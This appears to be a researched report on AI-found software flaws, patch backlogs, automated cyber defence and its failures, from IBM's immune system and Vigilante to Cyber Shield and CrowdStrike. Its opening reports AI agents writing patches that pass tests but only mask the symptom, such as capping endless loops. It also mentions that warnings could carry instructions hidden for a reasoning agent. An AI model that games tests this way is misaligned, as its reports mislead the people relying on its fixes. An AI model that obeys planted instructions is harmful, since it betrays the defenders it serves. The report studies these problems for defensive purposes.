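Zhang and colleagues also gave two simple agents a proof of vulnerability for each planted flaw and had them write patches. One agent produced 53 patches that stopped the crash and passed the automatic tests, but human reviewers found 20 of them wrong. The other agent produced 57 such patches, and reviewers found 26 of them wrong.

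Some of these patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause. When a program got stuck in an endless loop, for example, an agent would set an arbitrary limit on the number of repetitions. Another patch stopped a crash in an image library but gave the edges of images the wrong colours. The model fees for both agents came to $341, while checking the patches by hand took two person-weeks.

Both agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes. But a project's tests would still miss whatever its developers did not think to check. The finalists' own patches were between 23 and 100 per cent accurate. The system that reached 100 per cent fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch, although the flaws it patched may also have been easier.

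The contest did little to discourage bad patches. A system lost only 6 per cent of its score on a challenge if half its submissions there were wrong, and no patch ran on a live service. Outside a contest, a faulty patch can disable the machines it was meant to protect.

### Thousands of reports and hundreds of patches

AI models became much better at finding flaws in 2026. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious. In April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could repair important software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla, which develops Firefox, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the browser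 while testing the model. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, the partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. That figure comes from a survey of some partners and does not measure how many flaws they fixed.

Records are better for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the number of flaws Anthropic had reported and how many of those flaws developers had patched by May.

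| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6 per cent | 12 per cent |

Between those dates, the number of reports grew by about 21 a day and the number of patches by about three. At that patching rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the remaining 4,458 reported flaws, even if Anthropic sent no more. The real backlog is probably smaller, because Anthropic misses some unannounced patches and maintainers will decide some flaws are not worth fixing.

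Checking the findings is also slow. By November, outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws. They confirmed 94 per cent of the flaws they reviewed. Anthropic now sends many findings to maintainers unchecked, including through OSS Scanner, a free service that projects can join. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that testers examined 97 serious findings from an early version and rejected only one as invalid, though 11 were duplicates.

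Maintainers do not always accept that a reported bug is a vulnerability. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 scanner reports were not vulnerabilities, accepted six as minor and had yet to decide on nine. A real bug may be of no use to an attacker, so a high confirmation rate does not mean that most reports deserve a maintainer's time.

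VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, calls the project a "staggering failure". It counts only the 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, while Anthropic's own total is 629. The number of duplicates in the ledger also rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of Anthropic's own findings, so the rise does not support VulnCheck's view that other people are finding the flaws first.

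VulnCheck reports that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic. Developers may have fixed the others before attackers could exploit them, or attackers may have had no interest in them.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found the low number of patches strange and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding so outsiders can later check that nobody altered the record. Until Anthropic releases the details, outsiders have to take its word for how serious the flaws are.

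Organisations that control their own code fix it much faster. In the three weeks before the May count, Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Open-source projects depend on volunteers, and some of them asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. This suggests the main shortage is people who know the software, have the authority to change it and have time to check a patch. Better patch-writing models would help them only if the patches needed less checking.

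### When attackers find the same flaws

The protection a repair gives depends on whether attackers would have found the same flaw. Suppose a program has 20 flaws and an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of finding each one. The attacker then has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the defender repairs half of them at random, the chance is still 65 per cent. The defender must repair 18 of the 20 to reduce it to 19 per cent.

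The defender does much better if both sides search with similar models, because they will tend to find the same flaws. Repairing ten flaws could then remove nearly all of those the attacker would have found. Such overlap used to be less common. RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a commentary by Aybars Tuncdogan, cites RAND research that found attack programs for secret flaws stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years. Anthropic now sees different finders discovering the same flaw more often as models improve.

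The overlap also makes delay more dangerous. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that from January 2027 Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90. It will agree to longer timetables for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update. A shorter deadline puts pressure on slow developers, but attackers may learn the details before a patch exists.

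Releasing a patch does not end the danger either, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, then attack anyone who has not updated. CSA Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that the strongest models can reportedly cut the time to find a flaw and build an attack from months to hours. An organisation that installs updates once a month may therefore be exposed for weeks.

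### The patch wave

Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the software's developers release a fix, whether or not anyone has installed it. It found one flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. The flaw would have let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked genuine. The library's developers have fixed it, but a device is protected only once its software includes the new version.

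The NCSC expects many more such updates. On May 1 its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, predicted a "forced correction" of technical debt, the insecure and outdated code that organisations have put off replacing (Ramirez, 2026, *NCSC Warns UK to Prepare for AI-Driven Patch Wave*). He criticised the industry for putting short-term gains first (Computer Weekly, *UK's NCSC warns of 'wave of patches'*). The Record reports that the NCSC advises organisations to update internet-facing systems first and to automate updates where they can. Automatic updating is just a fixed rule, and it is probably the right one for most office computers.

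Patching is harder to automate for machines that have to keep running. A factory may have to stop production to update a controller and then test it with the equipment it controls. Some old machines cannot be patched at all, for example because the manufacturer has closed. The NCSC warns that some of this technology may no longer be viable if nobody can secure it.

In the meantime, an owner can use network segmentation to limit the machine's connections to one or two other machines. This leaves the flaw in place but makes it much harder to reach. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) likewise calls effective security controls the best line of defence as more flaws are discovered.

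AI can also help developers remove or block off code that outsiders don't need to reach. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes how Anthropic used Claude to look for such code in 25 projects. In OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, anyone could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code without logging in, even though the feature was off by default. After Anthropic reported this, OpenSSH's developers blocked access to about a fifth of the program's code before login.

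A change like this protects against every flaw in the blocked code, including those nobody has found. It is the clearest example of using intelligence in advance to make a simple rule effective. Like a patch, though, it does not protect against the use of stolen passwords, and the attacker who took over the technology company's practice network needed no software flaws.

### Training agents to attack

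Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that defenders should go further and train agents to break into systems. They reason that an AI attacker can try thousands of targets for very little money, so it can profit even if most attempts fail. Developers can train a model to refuse, or filter what it writes, but attackers can strip these safeguards from any model they run on their own computers. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that such attacks are inevitable, and that defenders need attacking agents of their own to predict which flaws criminals will use.

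One proposal is to train attacking agents on practice networks, where it is clear whether an attack has worked. These agents would stay inside isolated, audited networks, and developers would use the agents' discoveries to train separate agents that only detect and repair flaws. Stronger attacking agents would face stricter limits on where they may run and who may use them.

Part of this argument is already out of date. Zhuo and colleagues listed a best score of 28.9 per cent on CyberGym, a test in which an agent has to trigger flaws in large programs. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that this year's best models score above 85 per cent. Thousands of reports are already waiting for patches, so an agent that only finds more flaws would add to the queue.

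An agent that can carry out an attack is more useful for deciding which flaws to repair first. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, a patch was worth its drawbacks only if a rival could exploit the flaw, and maintainers now face a similar choice. A working attack also saves them time. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Help Net Security that an engineer can verify a flaw right away when the report includes a working attack.

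The same agent can also be used to attack anyone. Zhuo and colleagues accept that training a model to behave may not be enough to keep these skills from criminals, so they rely on access controls and isolation instead. But they also warn that restricted models can leak and that others can build equivalents, and the same risks would apply to the attackers they want to train. Isolation can fail too, as it did before the attack on Hugging Face.

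Anthropic already uses a version of staged access. It offers its most capable models with fewer safeguards through three tiers of access, and reserves the least restricted tier for a small group that tests systems such as power grids and flight systems. Anthropic vets that group's members with the US government. Restricting access this way keeps the models away from most criminals for a while, but it also shuts out many small organisations that could use them for defence.

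Tuncdogan is fairly optimistic about the long run. Hacking tools such as Metasploit caused similar alarm in the 2000s, and defenders soon made them part of routine testing. He thinks the danger is greatest before defenders adapt, and that adopting the new tools quickly can reduce most of the short-term risk. The figures for open-source software suggest that adoption may not be enough, because an organisation can start using a flaw-finding model in a day and still take months to repair what it finds. Training better attacking agents is easiest to justify where the defender can repair flaws about as fast as the agents find them, as Mozilla did with Firefox.

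## Sharing warnings and fixes among many defenders

If the first victim of an attack works out how the attacker got in, it can warn everyone else who runs the same software. Those organisations can then block the attack while they wait for a patch.

A warning saves more machines when more machines can raise the alarm. Suppose a worm picks its targets at random among the machines that run a vulnerable program, and *D* of those machines can detect it. If a warning reaches everyone instantly, the worm will on average have infected 1/(*D* + 1) of the other machines by the time it hits a detector. That is half of them with one detector and 1 per cent with 99. This average share does not depend on the worm's speed or the network's size.

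False warnings spread as easily as real ones. If 10,000 organisations each raise one false alarm a month and all act on each other's alarms, each will receive a false warning about every four minutes. An attacker can also send false warnings to make defenders cut off a harmless service or to hide a real warning among fakes.

A cautious defender could wait until several others report the same attack, but more machines would be infected in the meantime. In the same simple model, waiting for *k* detectors to report raises the average share of infected machines to *k*/(*D* + 1). With 99 detectors, requiring five reports instead of one raises this share from 1 to 5 per cent, and an attacker who controls five members can still invent a warning. It is much better if recipients can check warnings themselves.

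### Three ways to connect defenders

In a central arrangement, one body collects reports, analyses them and sends out fixes. In a federated one, each organisation runs its own defence and exchanges warnings with the others under agreed rules. In a peer-to-peer arrangement, machines pass warnings directly to their neighbours, which pass them on.

| | Speed | Whom a member has to trust | What can go wrong |
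|---|---|---|---|
| Central | Minutes to hours, longer if reports pile up | The centre | An attack on the centre, or a bad fix from it, affects everyone |
| Federated | As slow as each member's approval process | The other members and whoever admits them | Members ignore good warnings or act on bad ones |
| Peer-to-peer | Seconds | Every machine, unless members can check warnings | Hijacked machines flood the network or withhold warnings |

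### IBM's digital immune system

IBM built the best-known central system in the 1990s. IBM researcher David Chess suggested it in 1991, and most of the parts worked in the laboratory by 1994, according to Bussa's *The Future of Fighting Viruses*. IBM first showed it in public in October 1997, as the Los Angeles Times' *Hot Zone* (1997) reports.

*Blueprint for a computer immune system* (Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues, 1997) describes IBM antivirus software that kept a fingerprint of under 100 bytes for every program on a PC. When a program changed, the software tried to rebuild the original from the new version using the fingerprint. This usually works on an infected program, because most viruses keep the original intact so that it still runs and the user notices nothing. It hardly ever works after a legitimate update, which permanently replaces parts of the program, so a successful rebuild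 pointed to a virus. In laboratory tests, the method caught over 99 per cent of infections by viruses that left the original intact, and IBM had no confirmed false alarms from it in three years of use.

The PC then encrypted the suspect file and sent it to the organisation's administrator, who could check it for confidential material or let it go to IBM automatically. If IBM's computers did not recognise the virus, they released it in an isolated environment among decoy programs. The computers ran, opened and copied the decoys, and changed the date if necessary, until the virus infected some. Comparing infected decoys with clean ones showed how the virus attached itself and which parts were the same in every copy.

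The system chose a signature of 16 to 24 bytes from those parts, picking the sequence least likely to occur in harmless software, based on about 20,000 ordinary programs. It tested the signature and the removal instructions, then sent both to the infected PC. The analysis usually took less than two minutes for a virus in a program file and about five for one in a document. IBM expected to update 1,000 PCs in an organisation within half an hour and to offer the cure to other customers within hours.

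This defence was adaptive but not very intelligent. It produced a new response to each new virus, but always by the same procedure, and Bussa notes that a person took over when the procedure failed. The software on PCs also recognised only about 65 per cent of new document viruses at the time.

In Chess's early design, computers warned each other, but IBM moved to central analysis. Kephart and colleagues explain that the analysis needed a lot of computing power and a collection of infected files, which would have been risky to keep on customers' machines. The antivirus company Symantec licensed the system in 1999 and began selling it in October 2000. Its version put gateways between the customers and the laboratory. These recognised files the laboratory had already examined, so an outbreak would not overload the analysts' machines with copies of one virus. Bussa still worried that an attack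 on the only analysis centre could cut off service to everyone.

In 1997 a virus typically took months to spread around the world, so a cure within hours was fast. The Slammer worm reached half its potential victims in two or three minutes, about as long as IBM's analysis alone took.

Customers also had to trust IBM, because a digital signature proved that a cure came from IBM but not that it was correct. Bad cures were a problem at the time. When Kephart and colleagues tested a competitor's product, it botched 10 per cent of its repairs, though IBM had an interest in that result.

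### Vigilante's self-certifying alerts

*Vigilante* (Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2005) describes a system in which machines warn each other about worms without having to trust each other. A machine that detects a worm sends a self-certifying alert, which contains everything a receiver needs to test whether the alert is true.

The Slammer worm, for example, exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database program, SQL Server, that was much like the one in the image viewer. Its overlong message replaced the address of the program's next instruction with one that led to the worm's own code.

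A detector runs a monitored copy of SQL Server. It marks every byte that arrives from the network and tracks the marked bytes as the program copies them or calculates with them. If the program is about to run marked bytes as instructions, or jump to an address made from them, the detector stops it. This monitoring is too slow for a busy database, but a machine that doesn't need SQL Server can run a monitored copy only as a decoy.

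The detector then writes the alert, which contains the name and version of the program, the message that carried the attack, and the position in that message of the address that gave the worm control. The alert for Slammer is 457 bytes long.

Each receiver keeps a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the real one, with copies of the services it runs. To check the alert, the receiver replaces the worm's address with the address of a harmless function that only reports that it has run. It then sends the altered message to the copy of SQL Server. If the function runs, anyone who sends such a message can take control of the program, so the alert is true regardless of who sent it. If the function doesn't run, the receiver discards the alert.

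After a successful check, the receiver pauses the real database and builds a filter by replaying the attack and recording every condition the message must meet to take control. Slammer's message must begin with a byte of value 4, followed by bytes other than zero up to the critical address. A filter that checks only these conditions blocks every variant of the attack and no harmless messages. Unlike a virus signature, the filter still works if the attacker writes new code for every victim, because the message that delivers the code must exploit the same flaw.

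For other flaws, a filter broad enough to catch variants might also catch harmless messages, so Vigilante builds a second, exact filter. Vigilante blocks messages that match both filters and sends those that match only the broad one to the slow detector.

Costa and colleagues tested the system with Slammer, Code Red and Blaster, a worm that attacked Windows. The final time listed in the table comes from a chain of five machines, in which a detector's alert passed through three others before reaching a vulnerable one.

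| | Slammer | Blaster | Code Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the worm and write the alert | 0.018 s | 0.206 s | 2.667 s |
| Check the alert | 0.010 s | 0.018 s | 0.075 s |
| Build the filters | 0.024 s | 0.273 s | 3.402 s |
| From the worm's arrival at the detector to a confirmed warning at the vulnerable machine | 0.079 s | 0.305 s | 3.044 s |

The filters and the interception of network traffic took up at most about 2 per cent of a server's processing power. Keeping a virtual machine ready took less than 1 per cent.

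### How many detectors Vigilante needs

Costa and colleagues tested the system on a larger scale by simulating a network of 500,000 machines, 1,000 of which were relays that checked alerts and passed them on. When 0.1 per cent of the machines running the vulnerable program were detectors (75 of the 75,000 machines that Slammer could infect), each of the three worms infected less than 5 per cent of the rest.

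The simple model at the start of this section gives nearly the same answer. With 75 detectors, the worm infects on average 1/76 of the machines, or 1.3 per cent, before it reaches a detector. The alert then takes about 2.5 seconds to reach almost everyone, and in that time the simulated Slammer grows by about a third, to 1.8 per cent of the machines. A worm that by chance takes longer to reach a detector will do more damage.

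The number of detectors matters more than the share of machines that are detectors. If that share were 0.1 per cent, a company with 1,000 vulnerable machines would have one detector and could expect to lose about half its machines before the first alarm. It would gain far more from joining a large network than from improving its one detector.

The simulations included attacks on the warning system, in which infected machines constantly sent fake alerts to their neighbours. Vigilante still held the worms below 5 per cent. Machines pass on only alerts they have confirmed, so a fake one stops at the first neighbour. In a real network, each machine would also limit how many alerts it checks from any one neighbour, but Costa and colleagues left this protection out of the simulation to make the test harder. Vigilante became less effective when checking an alert took a full second, when the worm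 spread eight times as fast as Slammer, or when it started from 10,000 machines.

Vigilante still relies on a trusted central authority to give each machine an identity, because otherwise an attacker could join under thousands of names. The receiver's check can also miss a real attack, for example one that depends on precise timing, and the receiver then ignores a true warning. An alert also contains most of the information needed to carry out the attack, so an attacker who joins the network can use it against machines that do not take part.

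Even so, Vigilante suggests that most machines in a distributed defence need very little intelligence. Detecting Code Red and writing the alert took 36 times as long as checking the alert. A detector can be slow, expensive and sometimes wrong, because each neighbour that receives a false alert needs only a moment to check it. The detector could even be a language model that occasionally reports threats that don't exist. A few intelligent but unreliable detectors can therefore protect thousands of simple machines, provided that the simple machines can test the kind of claims the detectors make.

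### The UK's Cyber Shield

The NCSC plans a federated defence for the whole UK, called Cyber Shield. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, announced the idea in April 2026 and asked AI companies to help build it, according to Computer Weekly's *UK to build 'national cyber shield' to protect against AI cyber threats*. In May, Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, the NCSC's parent agency, said the shield would be operational within five years. Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* lists energy, water, healthcare, transport and finance among the sectors the shield would protect. Computer Weekly reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, set out the design in July.

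The design pairs "red" agents, which probe an organisation's systems for weaknesses, with "blue" agents, which defend those systems in real time. The Record reports that organisations would keep control of the agents they own. A red agent at a water company might find, for example, that a remote login page still accepts the manufacturer's password. A blue agent could change the password and warn the agents at other water companies.

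The NCSC says that Cyber Shield needs six core functions. ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*, The Record and Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* group the work differently, but between them they describe:

- AI that is reliable and explainable enough for owners to let it make significant changes to live systems
- automated scanning of important British networks for exposed flaws
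- automated blocking of known malicious domains and networks across the country
- repair of flaws without human involvement
- coordinated detection and response
- federated agents that can identify, trust and communicate with each other

These functions need very different amounts of intelligence. A fixed program can scan for known flaws or block a list of domains, and The Record notes that national scanning already exists in some form. Fully autonomous repair does not exist yet, and the NCSC acknowledges that some of the functions need significant progress. According to ITPro, the agents would first look for flaws and threats, later repair them, and eventually share what they learn and contain intruders. The NCSC plans to test the tools with defenders in government and critical sectors before moving to commercial products.

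The timetable may be too slow. According to SecurityWeek, when the NCSC published the design it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack on real-world systems from start to finish, but it expected such attacks soon. In November, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, or by late 2028. The five-year timetable, counted from Keast-Butler's speech, runs to May 2031. The earlier stages could help before then, but the NCSC's annual review still describes Cyber Shield as a programme to build AI agents for detection, analysis and response.

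### Doubts about Cyber Shield

Practitioners mostly welcome the plan but question whether it will work. Pete Luban of AttackIQ told ITPro that the biggest challenge will be getting government, infrastructure operators and private companies to share intelligence "in a way that is trusted and actionable".

With self-certifying alerts, a water company would not have to trust a bank's agent, because it could rerun the attack on a copy of its own software. The bank would also risk less by sharing, since an alert like Vigilante's identifies a program and includes the message that compromises it, but need not contain the bank's own files. IBM's customers, by contrast, had to send in the infected document.

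In Professional Security's *Cyber shield comments*, Kevin Marriott of Immersive asks whether anyone will prioritise and fix the flaws a national scanner finds, or whether the findings will "disappear into the abyss". The backlog of reported but unpatched flaws in open-source software suggests he is right to worry.

Rik Ferguson of Forescout supports the plan but warns that a wrong action in a hospital or a factory can be as disruptive as an attack. He also says AI cannot make up for unpatched systems or weak network segmentation. All three commentators work for security companies, which could gain business from Cyber Shield, but their doubts do not obviously favour their own products.

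The plan emphasises agents that can identify and trust each other. Proof of identity keeps strangers out, but a member's warning may still be false, either because an attacker has hijacked the member's agent or because the agent is wrong.

Nationwide blocking of malicious domains is especially vulnerable to this because a receiver cannot replay a domain name to check whether it is malicious. Even a true warning can lead to a bad decision. For example, an agent could correctly report that the notification services carried the internet provider's stolen data, but blocking those services nationwide would break many harmless programs.

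### Checking warnings about AI attackers

A warning about a worm describes what the next victim will face, but an AI attacker can change its methods between targets. Different attacks often exploit the same weaknesses, though, and a defender can check for them without knowing who will attack or how.

| Warning | How a receiver could check it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A certain message takes control of a certain program | Send it to a sealed copy of the program | Whether anyone will use it |
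| A product comes with a password that attackers know | Try the password on its own equipment | Whether an intruder has already used it |
| One of the receiver's access keys is on a public website | See whether the key still works | Whether anyone has copied it |
| A pattern of activity means that an intruder is present | Run the rule on last month's records and count the alarms | Whether it would catch a real intruder |
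| An internet address belongs to an attacker | Search its own records for contact with the address | Whether the address is malicious |
| A partner's account is in an intruder's hands | Ask the partner through another channel | Whether the partner knows |

Attackers who use ARTEX and similar tools often rely on weaknesses that a simple program can test for in seconds, such as an unchanged password or an exposed key. A red agent that found one of these weaknesses could send out the test with its warning, and every receiver could run the test and fix the weakness if it had it. The test has to be as harmless as Vigilante's, so receivers should run only a few approved types of test, not whatever program a stranger sends.

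Each alert protects against only one software flaw, so unknown flaws are harder to deal with if AI makes them plentiful. Suppose an attacker has 20 flaws in the same program and launches a new worm each time an alert stops the last one. With Slammer's 75 detectors and instant warnings, each worm infects on average 1/76 of the machines not yet infected. After 20 worms, the attacker has infected about 23 per cent of all the vulnerable machines. AI models now find thousands of flaws, whereas a collection of 20 would once have been extraordinary.

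Defenders can only partly test a shared rule about behaviour. IBM compared its virus signatures with 20,000 ordinary programs to check for false alarms, and a defender can similarly run a new rule on its own past activity. This would expose a careless rule, or a malicious one meant to block everyday traffic. But a test on June's records would not reveal that a rule blocks the software used for year-end accounts.

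Replay does not help when the intruder uses a real account, because the attack consists of requests that the account is allowed to make. Repeating them would show only that the account works. To judge such a warning, the receiver must consider what the account's owner normally does, how reliable the sender is and what else has happened on the network. A reasoning agent could do this better than a fixed rule, but the sender could mislead it with a plausible story or with instructions hidden in the warning.

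A defender that receives a warning it cannot check can still respond in ways that do little harm if the warning is false. It might throttle a suspect account for an hour, or ask the user to confirm a login by phone, while it looks for evidence in its own records.

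## Harm caused by the defence itself

A defence that acts on a false alarm cuts people off from systems they need, which may be what an attacker wanted. Better detectors reduce this harm, but by less than one might expect, because attacks are rare compared with other network activity. Axelsson (2000) calculated the effect of this rarity in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*.

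### Why most alarms are false

Let *b* be the base rate, here the share of sessions (periods of activity by one user) that are attacks. Let *d* be the share of attacks that a detector catches, and *a* the share of harmless sessions that wrongly set it off. Real alarms then come from a share *bd* of all sessions and false alarms from a share (1 − *b*)*a*, so the share of alarms that are real is

*r* = *bd*/(*bd* + (1 − *b*)*a*)

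In the earlier example of a company's logins, one login in 100,000 belonged to an intruder and the detector wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 100 was real. That detector caught every attack, but the share of alarms that were real would be almost the same if it caught 99 per cent of them.

If only one in 100,000 harmless sessions triggered a false alarm, about half of all alarms would be real. Axelsson concludes that a detector's usefulness depends mainly on how well it suppresses false alarms, not on how many attacks it recognises.

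His own example was a small office network with two intrusions a day, for which he set a target of less than one false alarm per 100,000 events. A few of the detectors whose test results he reviewed came close, but several raised between ten and a thousand times as many. Those detectors are long out of date, but the formula still applies. He expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers produce more harmless records while intrusions grow more slowly. AI-enabled attacks could counter that trend by making intrusions more common. Even if attacks became ten times as common in the example above, though, only about 9 per cent of the alarms would be real.

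A second detector helps much more, provided it makes different mistakes. If it is as accurate as the first and the defence acts only when both raise an alarm, then in ten million sessions containing 100 attacks, the defence will act on about 98 attacks and ten harmless sessions. But an administrator doing unusual maintenance at midnight may well set off both detectors. Researchers have to study the false alarms to learn how often this happens, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher et al., 2022) argues that they should analyse false alarms as carefully as detected attacks.

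### How certain a defence has to be

An alarm that is probably false can still be worth acting on. Let *C*_false be the cost of acting against something harmless, and *C*_miss the cost of leaving a real attack alone. If the alarm is real with probability *r*, acting costs (1 − *r*)*C*_false on average and doing nothing costs *rC*_miss. Acting is cheaper when (1 − *r*)*C*_false is less than *rC*_miss, which means

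*r* > *C*_false/(*C*_false + *C*_miss)

The harm figures in this example are invented. A missed attack does 1,000 units of harm. Isolating a laptop by mistake does 1 unit, because its owner loses an hour or so, while closing a hospital's network by mistake does 500. Combining the rule with the formula for *r* also gives the highest acceptable false-alarm rate for each action, which is very nearly *bd* × *C*_miss/*C*_false. The last column again assumes that one session in 100,000 is an attack and that the detector catches 99 per cent of attacks.

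| Action | Cost if wrong | Certainty needed | False alarms the defence can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | 1 | 0.1 per cent | 1 in 100 harmless sessions |
| Disconnect a mail server | 50 | 4.8 per cent | 1 in 5,000 |
| Close a hospital network | 500 | 33 per cent | 1 in 50,000 |

The detector in the example, which raises one false alarm per 1,000 harmless sessions, is accurate enough to isolate laptops but far too inaccurate for any other action in the table. In a company where 1,000 employees each start ten sessions a day, it would wrongly isolate ten laptops a day, so each employee would lose an hour about once every 100 days. The company faces one attack every ten days and would stop nearly all of them.

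Reversible actions that do little harm therefore need much less judgement than more harmful ones. The last column also shows that engineers can make automatic action safer by reducing either the harm each action does or the number of false alarms. Cutting either to a tenth has the same effect. Giving the laptop's owner a button that restores access after a phone call may be easier than building a detector that raises a tenth as many false alarms.

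The rule also explains why a machine can act on alarms that people would ignore. Axelsson cites studies of power stations and factories suggesting that most operators would stop trusting a device if half its alarms were false. A program still responds to the next alarm after 99 false ones. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a choice between acting on every alarm, which is expensive, and ignoring them, which makes the detector useless. It proposes policies based on waiting times. For example, a defence could throttle an account on the first alarm and isolate it only if a second follows.

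However, the rule sets the threshold for drastic actions too low. It counts the cost of closing the hospital's network only when the alarm is false, but the hospital loses its network even when the alarm is real. If the action costs the same in both cases, the defence should act only when *r* is greater than the cost of the action divided by *C*_miss. This raises the hospital's threshold from 33 to 50 per cent and leaves the laptop's at 0.1 per cent.

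It also treats every alarm separately. If a new version of the payroll program looks suspicious to the detector, every laptop in the company may set off an alarm on the same morning. Isolating one laptop interrupts one person's work for an hour, but isolating all of them stops work across the company. The worst accidents with automated defences have happened when they took a small action on many machines at once.

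### The Welchia worm

In August 2003 the Blaster worm was spreading through a flaw in Windows. Someone released a second worm, Welchia (also called Nachi), that broke in through the same flaw, removed Blaster, and downloaded and installed Microsoft's patch. Smarter MSP, an IT vendor's blog, reports that the author programmed Welchia to delete itself starting January 1, 2004.

Welchia searched for computers by sending pings, short messages used to check whether a machine is there. Smarter MSP blames the pings for clogging networks. Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* blames the patch downloads, which could bring down a large company's network when too many PCs tried to fetch the file at once. Both probably contributed. One copy of Welchia made little difference to a network, but thousands of copies did the same thing at the same time without coordination.

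The worm reached the US Navy's network on August 18. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that it infected thousands of PCs and saturated the network, which an official called a sort of inadvertent denial-of-service attack (one that makes a system unusable by overloading it). IT World Canada reports the Navy as saying that the worm affected only the unclassified part of the network, and that earlier reports of the Navy taking the network offline were wrong. According to Smarter MSP, Blaster had never infected this network, so there was no infection for Welchia to remove. Welchia also disrupted visa processing at the US State Department and forced Air Canada to check in passengers by hand.

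The Navy was preparing to install the same patch, and the official wished it had done so two days earlier. Welchia was therefore installing a patch the machines needed, and a more intelligent worm might have chosen the same one. But Welchia had no limit on its own speed. The virus throttle would have correctly treated it as an attack, because it contacted large numbers of new machines, as a hostile worm does.

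In *Re: msblast.d and a review of defensive worms* (2003), Nicholas Weaver, who had helped model the spread of Code Red, cited a report that Welchia had made three quarters of the Navy's network unusable. He called it "the final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. That is too strong if it covers every defence that runs on many machines. Welchia broke into computers without their owners' consent. Vigilante's alerts spread even faster, but each one is small, and machines accept it only if their owners have joined the system.

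### The CrowdStrike update

The machines that failed on July 19, 2024 were running CrowdStrike's Falcon, endpoint protection software that their owners had chosen and paid for. Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can watch other programs start and block malicious ones. A crash in the kernel stops the whole computer rather than just one program.

CrowdStrike regularly sends the software small files of rules that describe suspicious behaviour, so that customers do not have to wait for a new version. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files went wrong:

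1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a new type of rule to catch attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs pass messages to each other. The definition listed 21 pieces of information for each rule to check, but the software supplied only 20.
2. Testers did not notice, because the rules they used accepted any value for the 21st piece, so the software never tried to read it. The first rules sent to customers did the same.
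3. On July 19, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that did check the 21st piece.
4. An automatic validator approved the file, because it also assumed that the software would supply 21.
5. On customers' machines, the software tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20, went past the end of the list into other memory, and crashed Windows.

More than 8.5 million Windows machines went down, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* says the machines repeatedly crashed and restarted. Ten days later, about 99 per cent of the Windows machines that normally reported to CrowdStrike were back online.

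The failure involved neither a false alarm nor AI. CrowdStrike describes the rules in these files as separate from the AI in its product. A defence of the simplest kind thus did more damage than most attackers do. Simple rules are easier to predict than a reasoning agent, but this helps only if someone tests the rules on the software that will run them.

CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch and made the software check the length of the list before reading from it. It now tests every new rule, including with specific values in each field, and releases rules in stages, starting with a small group of machines. Customers can choose where and when they receive new rules. CrowdStrike also hired two outside companies to review its code and began an independent review of its quality checks from development to release.

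### The outages of November 2026

Between November 12 and 18, 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, several large banks, Apple, United Airlines and the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Federal Aviation Administration halted flights across the United States. Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, reports that Senator Mark Warner's office linked the NSA and bank outages to badly installed patches for flaws that AI had found. Many people had suspected an attack.

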